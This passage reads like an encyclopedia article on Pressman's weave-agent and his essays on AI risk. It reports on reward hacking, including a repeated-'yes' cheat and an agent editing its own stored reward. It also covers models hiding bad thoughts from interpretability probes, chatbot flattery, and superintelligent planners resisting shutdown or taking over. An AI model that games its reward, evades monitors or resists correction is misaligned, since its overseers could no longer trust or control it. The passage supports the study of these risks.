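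For the weave-agent, this means that whatever answers the evaluation questions needs a good representation of human values, and whatever writes the questions must avoid ones that are easy to game, even after heavy training. The agent should also start out ethical, so that it doesn't propose unethical actions in the first place. Pressman planned regular rounds of further training to connect the agent's new experiences with its established values. He compared these rounds to dreaming or prayer.

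This is a useful way to divide the problem, but each part is still hard. A planner can check its plans against human values only as well as its evaluator understands those values. Making the questions resist gaming also turned out to be difficult in practice.

### Training the agent and the "yes" problem

Pressman later trained the weave-agent by reinforcement learning, and has written that most of the project went into mitigating Goodharting. One example of Goodharting is the repeated "yes" that Pressman had already reported in MiniHF. By Pressman's account after the agent project, such a habit starts as a tic, with the model occasionally repeating the word. Those outputs score higher, so training makes the repetition more frequent, and the tic can grow into a deliberate strategy for cheating.

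A simple case shows why it helps to stop the habit early. Suppose that a model cheats with probability p, and that cheating earns an extra reward A. A basic policy-gradient method, which adjusts the model to increase its average reward, pushes the log-odds of cheating upwards in proportion to

p(1 − p)A

If the model cheats once in a hundred attempts, the push is about 0.01A. If a designer has cut that rate to once in ten thousand, for instance by penalizing repeated words, the push is a hundred times weaker, and the model can learn the real task before cheating becomes dominant.

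Pressman calls this remedy "just a baby gate". The formula applies to a model that learns only from what it happens to do, but a planner can discover a cheat by thinking ahead, without having tried it. If the evaluator gives its highest score to a string of yeses, a sufficiently capable planner will notice. It will also notice that its reward is stored somewhere in the physical world, where changing the number may be easier than doing the work. Pressman sees the same flaw in plans for corrigibility (keeping an AI open to correction and shutdown). In Pressman's view, these plans depend on preventing a very capable planner from noticing obvious facts.

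The remedy therefore only gives time to teach the model something better. Pressman draws an analogy to heroin, which most people could make a plan to get but choose not to because they have learned in advance to fear the consequences. To give an agent a similar aversion, he would have it write its own goals and tests for the stages of a long task, and would begin training on tasks whose final results can be verified. An agent that cheats on its own intermediate tests will then usually fail the whole task, so it learns not to deceive itself. He would keep the rewards it gives itself along the way small, and reserve large rewards for when a plan has clearly worked.

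This is a plausible way to discourage self-deception, but it depends on the final check. In the tic-tac-toe game, no number of yes answers would have changed the server's record of the winner. But the agent's actions are general Python programs, and if one of them edited the record, training would reward the edit. An aversion to self-deception learned on verifiable tasks also might not carry over to work such as essay writing, where the final judge may again be a language model.

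Pressman finds it hopeful that the problem appears so early, because if agents that cheat can't complete long tasks, developers will have to deal with cheating before they can build generally capable agents. The worst case would be an agent that shows no sign of the problem until it is superintelligent. Pressman's account of the training is brief and gives no scores, so it is better evidence that Goodharting was a persistent obstacle than that the countermeasures worked.

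The latest dated material on the agent's code is the log of 23 December 2024, and by 2025 Pressman was writing about the reinforcement learning project in the past tense. Neither the specification nor the log names an employer or a funder. It is unclear what software Pressman has been working on in 2026.

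## Essays on language models and AI risk

Pressman's essays are mostly about what language models are and what AI might do to people. These are the main posts on LessWrong in 2025 and 2026:

- *Commentary On The Turing Apocrypha* (mid-2025), posted in the form of Claude Opus 4's review.
- *On “ChatGPT Psychosis” and LLM Sycophancy* (21 July 2025). Pressman explains why some people become delusional while talking to chatbots.
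- The Wikipedia article on Sydney (summer 2025). As JD-P (2025), Pressman had put a copy on GitHub on 3 June. The *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, includes it.
- *JDP Reviews IABIED* (19 September 2025), about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has 74 points and 21 comments in LessWrong's *IABIED* listing.
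- *Varieties of Doom* (November 2025), Pressman's longest statement on AI risk.
- A post on next-token prediction (after *Varieties of Doom*). Pressman thinks many people find the idea simpler than it is.
- *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to …* (also after *Varieties of Doom*), on whether developers should train a model against tools that read its internal activity.

The book review also appears on Pressman's MiniHF website, and Pressman's personal website has an archive of tweets. In the comments on Zvi's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Pressman sends readers there to search for "Goodhart" and "Reward model".

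*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 warning by Yudkowsky that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Pressman answers that this depends on how easily the model can hide a feature without damaging its own thinking, and on how strongly training favours the misbehaviour. A simple probe would probably fail against a system that avoids shutdown because nearly every plan works better if it keeps running. A deeper method might succeed if developers used it early to steer a model away from a cheat it doesn't need. Pressman advises asking people who train on probes why their detector should outlast the misbehaviour, and yelling at them because they almost certainly have no answer.

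### Chatbot delusions and model minds

The essay on ChatGPT partly defends the technology. Pressman points out that with 122 million daily users, some people will coincidentally have a first psychotic episode while using ChatGPT, and that journalists like such stories. But he also thinks ChatGPT's flattery is real. He blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings, so the model learns to praise people because they like it. He recommends Constitutional AI or similar methods instead.

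Another cause is what he calls "ontological vertigo", in which someone who has heard that a chatbot is only statistics meets one that seems to have emotions and no longer knows what to believe. Pressman knows of at least three cases in which this was a crucial part of the model's influence. He wants ChatGPT to warn users that language models have complex emergent behaviours, including simulated emotion, and that any mystical messages or "glitches" are fiction.

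Yudkowsky and Soares take such cases as evidence that AIs steer towards strange outcomes nobody asked for. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how Allan Brooks escaped a delusion partly by asking a second model, which quickly identified the first one's claims as ungrounded. *New York Times* journalists then found that the second model could fail in the same way. Pressman's explanation fits the same facts, since human ratings can reward flattery without anyone wanting its results. The journalists' test does suggest that the problem extends beyond ChatGPT, the model involved in all the cases that reach his inbox.

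Pressman considers language models sapient, meaning self-aware, but is unsure whether they are sentient, meaning that they feel anything. His evidence includes a finding that models claim to be conscious when researchers suppress their tendency to lie, and deny it when researchers amplify that tendency. This suggests that the denials are partly a pretence learned in training. It doesn't show that the claims are true, because a model that learned about minds from human writing could sincerely describe itself as conscious and be wrong.

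### The review of Yudkowsky and Soares

Pressman, posting as jdp, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *JDP Reviews IABIED*. The book's thesis, as LessWrong quotes it, is that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence using anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Pressman disagrees with this but agrees with most of the book's individual statements. He is pleased that the word "paperclip" never appears, and that the authors predict an AI with favourite things that probably don't include people, instead of one that wants meaningless squiggles. He finds the parables that open the chapters appalling, because he thinks an account of a real emergency wouldn't begin with "once upon a time".

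In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how to get human values into a machine before it became too powerful to correct. Pressman claims in the review that this problem has "basically been solved", because a language model can already judge actions from something like a human perspective. But he does not think this solves alignment. He argues that a judge with human abilities can't tell whether a superintelligence's plan is good or only looks good. The judge would also have to become superintelligent, through training that starts from human values and extends them to unfamiliar cases, which may not be possible. A system with mistaken beliefs about physics will correct them when they conflict with reality, but a system that drifts away from human values will not correct itself in this way.

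Pressman made a similar claim about Bostrom in *Varieties of Doom*, and several readers protested that in the passage he cited, the AI understands what its makers meant but doesn't care. He clarified that he meant designers can now have a good representation of a concept such as happiness when they specify the goal, without waiting for a superintelligence to form one. A commenter replied that nobody can extract the exact concept from a model or train another model to pursue it. Pressman partly agrees. He rejects "alignment by default" and says naive training on a language model's judgements will certainly go wrong, but he describes the problem as having gone from impossible in principle to "merely tricky". His own agent's repeated "yes" is better evidence that naive training goes wrong than that the problem is merely tricky.

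The reviewer Zvi Mowshowitz found Pressman's criticism hostile and esoteric, and suspected that much of the supporting argument was missing. In reply, Pressman spelled out one premise, that humans don't extend their values to new situations without first changing. People hated the phonograph and rock music, then grew to like them. On this view, even a person's mind copied into a computer would be a poor judge of a superintelligence's stranger plans. A commenter who favours such copies objected that people learn continuously, and that a judgement reached after some experience is still a generalization of their values. This is a good defence of a copied person who can keep learning, but it doesn't apply to a frozen evaluator like MiniHF's.

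*The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book, has an alternative title questioning whether critics disagree much with the book's core thesis. That doubt is easy to raise about Pressman. In his review, he describes superintelligent planners that resist shutdown or seize control of the button that marks a problem as solved, and he says the heads of AI laboratories don't understand the danger. He leaves out his reasons for rejecting the thesis because they would take too long to explain, but *Varieties of Doom*, published two months later, gives many of them.

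### The outer layers of doom

Pressman had privately put his p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, at 12%. He stopped giving a figure in public because "doom" covers outcomes that differ morally and call for different policies. He imagines someone in 1900 who sees a 20% chance of disaster from the greenhouse effect but reasonably opposes banning industrial machinery. An opponent could accuse that person of gambling with everyone's lives. Pressman also thinks that people who stop believing in one kind of doom tend to become anxious about another, so he describes doom as an onion with seven layers.

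The first layer is existential ennui. Machines might satisfy every human desire better than other people can, including the desire for company, and people would have to live with being inferior even if the AI were benevolent. The second is the loss of hope that superintelligence will abolish death, a hope Pressman considers central to LessWrong. Many there had expected a small group to build an AI that rapidly improved itself and then made everyone safe. AI turned out to depend heavily on computing power, which favours large companies, so Pressman expects something closer to business as usual. People might then grow old and die, or live on an income that buys much less than they had imagined.

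Pressman also doubts that economically useless humans could keep a large share of the world's capital. A commenter on *Varieties of Doom* replied that the whole Earth would be such a tiny share of an advanced AI economy that taking it would not be worth even a slight risk of instability.

In the third layer, which Pressman considers the most likely outcome, wars kill people faster than births replace them. As machines become cheaper than soldiers and workers, states lose their reason to reverse falling birth rates. South Korea's is already 0.72 children per woman. None of this requires superintelligence, so a treaty against superintelligence wouldn't prevent it. Pressman compares people to American horses, whose numbers peaked at about 26.5 million around 1920 and stood at 6.7 million in 2023. He stresses that about 1.3 million American horses and mules went to the First World War. That is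 only 5% of the peak. The war may help explain why the population stopped growing, but the later collapse came from machines replacing horses. The analogy therefore supports his point about economics better than his point about war.

### A successor species and the two buttons

In the fourth layer, AI kills humanity and replaces it. Pressman calls this an atrocity, but does not think the future would necessarily be worthless. If the successors had learned from human culture, kept learning and had humanlike motives, he would value their future perhaps 70% as much as ours.

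He then asks the reader to choose between two buttons. The first stands for a 30-year pause in AI development, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills 95% of people and ends industrial civilization for good. The second stands for building AI, with a 10% chance that a successor species kills everyone and settles the universe.

| | Pause | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good human future | 85% | 90% |
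| Value of the bad outcome | About 0 | 0.7 |
| Expected value | 0.85 | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.97 |

The collapse counts as roughly zero because it forfeits so much. A population like that of 1600, surviving for a million years, would live about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ years in total. Bostrom's lower bound for a civilization that spreads through space is 10³⁴ years. Pressman would press the second button unless it created a paperclip maximizer, an AI that fills the universe with something worthless. In that case he would choose the pause.

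His numbers don't support this exception. If the successor's future is worth nothing, building AI still scores 0.90 against 0.85. Concern for people now alive doesn't change the answer either, since the pause kills 14% of them on average and building kills 10%. If p is the chance of an AI takeover and v is the value of the future that follows, the pause wins only when

p(1 − v) > 0.15

With p at 10%, v would have to be below −0.5, meaning a future with the paperclip maximizer would be much worse than an empty universe, for instance because the machine also destroyed civilizations elsewhere.

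The exception also arises at a higher takeover risk. If that risk, p, is between 15% and 50%, pausing is better if the successor is worthless, but building is better if the successor is worth 70%. Pressman's moral distinction therefore matters most to people who think takeover is more likely than it is in the example.

Building AI might also leave some risk of nuclear war. If that risk is above 5.6%, the pause is better than building a possible paperclip maximizer, but the risk has to exceed 12.4% before the pause is better than building a possible successor worth 70%. Pressman has reason to accept that some risk of nuclear war would remain, because his third layer predicts automated wars, perhaps starting over Taiwan. However, his example assumes that the pause removes the AI risk completely, although someone could still build a dangerous AI when it ends.

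Some commenters thought 70% was far too high. One suggested that the worth of a future is limited by whichever human value it satisfies least, so a future lacking only novelty, consciousness or happiness could be almost worthless. But if p is 10%, the choice of button is the same at 70%, 7% or zero. The argument depends on the two risks, and Pressman offers little evidence for either, though he asks readers to judge the choice separately from its premises.

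### The paperclip maximizer

Pressman considers the fifth layer, the paperclip maximizer, Yudkowsky's main contribution to thinking about the future. Earlier writers had assumed that humanity's successors would resemble humans. In Pressman's updated version of Yudkowsky's argument, humans are kind because they evolved with relatives to protect and allies to keep. Intelligence does not require that evolutionary history. It combines prediction, as in a language model, with a search for actions that reach a goal, as in a chess program. A language model can learn to be unkind, while a chess program has no representation of kindness.

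So someone has to build kindness into an AI, and even that may not be enough. A planner searches for whatever scores highest on its representation of the goal. The harder it searches, the more it exploits accidental features of that representation, and it can steer even a kind language model into unkind actions. If nobody can measure how much search the goal can withstand, the result may be something that makes no sense to humans, such as a universe full of paperclip-shaped molecules.

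Pressman doubts that the first human-level AIs will be like this, partly because different neural networks seem to learn similar representations of the world. Researchers can now translate between the embeddings of separately trained models without examples of matching pairs, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of alien minds.

Another reason is progress on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a network labels, for instance, an apple as a dog. Critics took them as proof that networks lack humanlike concepts. Madry and colleagues, and later Fort and colleagues, trained networks that are harder to fool. To make such a network misread a handwritten digit, an attacker has to change the digit so that it looks like a different one to people too.

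Both kinds of evidence have limits. A commenter on *Varieties of Doom* noted that Fort's method makes the network give consistent answers across blurred and sharp versions of a picture, so humanlike features may appear only when designers impose the right constraint. Another pointed out that the translation experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters. The same commenter quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that repeating reinforcement learning with a different random seed gives a model a slightly different personality. Reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of computing power, and it shapes a model's goals.

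Pressman concedes that even if all models represent the world in the same way, they can have very different goals, and a company with enough hardware could give a powerful planner a stupid goal. In the comments on his review, he goes further and calls the alienness of AI minds "a total red herring", since a very humanlike mind would be just as dangerous with a superintelligent planner inside it. His case against the paperclip maximizer therefore rests more on how developers are likely to build agents than on what networks learn.

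### Would successors be worth having?

Pressman borrows Yudkowsky's standard that a good future contains "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". He breaks this down into six properties and estimates each.

| Property of AI successors | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 80% | Language models already seem self-aware, although search programs do not |
| More than one mind | 90% | Distances in space would separate them |
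| Care about each other | 99%, if they want fun | Fun is better with willing partners |
| Get bored | 90% | Text predictors fall into loops and need a way out |
| Don't tamper with their own rewards | 80% | Agents that cheat can't finish long tasks |
| Keep learning actively | 90% | The successful agent designs so far do this |

The product of the six properties' probabilities is 46%, which Pressman lowers to a third because the list is incomplete. He leaves out a seventh property, the feeling of free will, which he puts at 50% but does not consider essential.

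Multiplying the figures assumes that the properties are independent, as one commenter noticed. They probably aren't, since the same design choices affect several of them. Even if each of Pressman's estimates is right, the chance of having all six properties could be anywhere from 29% to 80%.

He then multiplies the chances that each property is missing and offers the result, 0.0000004, as an estimate of the probability of the paperclip scenario. Commenters found several faults in this step. If there is only one mind, it has no others to care about, so the chance of not caring should be 100% rather than 1%. This correction raises the result a hundredfold, but only to 0.00004. Yudkowsky also holds that losing any one essential property destroys nearly all the value, and on that view the relevant figure is the 54% chance that at least one is missing.

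The best objection is that none of the six properties concerns the AI's goal. A self-aware group of AIs that cooperate, avoid loops and learn constantly could still have the goal of making paperclips. Pressman's tiny number is the chance of getting an AI with none of the listed properties, which is different from the chance of getting one that makes paperclips. He advises readers to take his figures "seriously but not literally", but this one is a poor guide even to the order of magnitude of the paperclip risk.

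His 80% estimate for reward tampering also depends on the hope that the problem will appear in weak systems first. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a passage with the opposing view, that a weak AI's failed takeover may teach developers something but gives them no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. The critic replying to the passage objects that this argument relies on unstated assumptions. The dispute is partly about whether the same countermeasures keep working as AI planners improve.

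### Recipes for ruin and the end of humanism

The sixth layer is what the scientist Michael Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a discovery that would let someone destroy civilization. Pressman considers this much more likely than a paperclip maximizer. He worries least about computer attacks, because defenders can use AI to search their own code for flaws first and eventually to rewrite it securely. As evidence that attacks are getting harder, he says the price of an iPhone exploit that requires no action by the victim rose from about $2 million in 2020 to $5 million in 2025. Greater demand could also explain the increase.

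Pressman worries most about biological threats. A microbe built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules could attack crops or the oceans, and nobody could guard every farm and forest. He expects much wider surveillance as a result. Although he takes this danger seriously, he suspects that many opponents of open AI models talk about bioweapons mainly because they frighten lawmakers, and he notes that the same argument would also have applied to the Internet.

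The seventh layer is that AI might torture people instead of killing them. Pressman refuses to go into detail because he thinks that spreading such ideas makes them more likely to come true. He recalls Yudkowsky dismissing the possibility by arguing that nobody would get close enough to alignment to build a machine capable of spite, and offers Sydney as a counterexample.

Pressman argues that democracy and human rights spread because states that could arm many motivated citizens defeated those that could not. He predicts that drones will end that advantage, and humanism with it, so people might stop treating each other decently. He concludes that today's values are the product of unusual luck and that a civilization rebuilt after a nuclear war might not share them, which gives him a further reason not to wait.

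Commenters disputed Pressman's history, objecting that Athens was a democracy long before firearms and that Canada became one without a revolution. Another reader argued that ordinary workers' loss of usefulness can't explain a decline in humanism that has already happened, because economies still need them, and blamed the Internet instead. The most damaging reply accepted much of Pressman's account but argued that if values follow power, and a few companies control the most powerful AI, those companies will align it with their own wishes. Developing AI sooner would then preserve humanist values only if the people in charge chose to build those values into it, and the commenter trusted none of the companies' leaders to do so.
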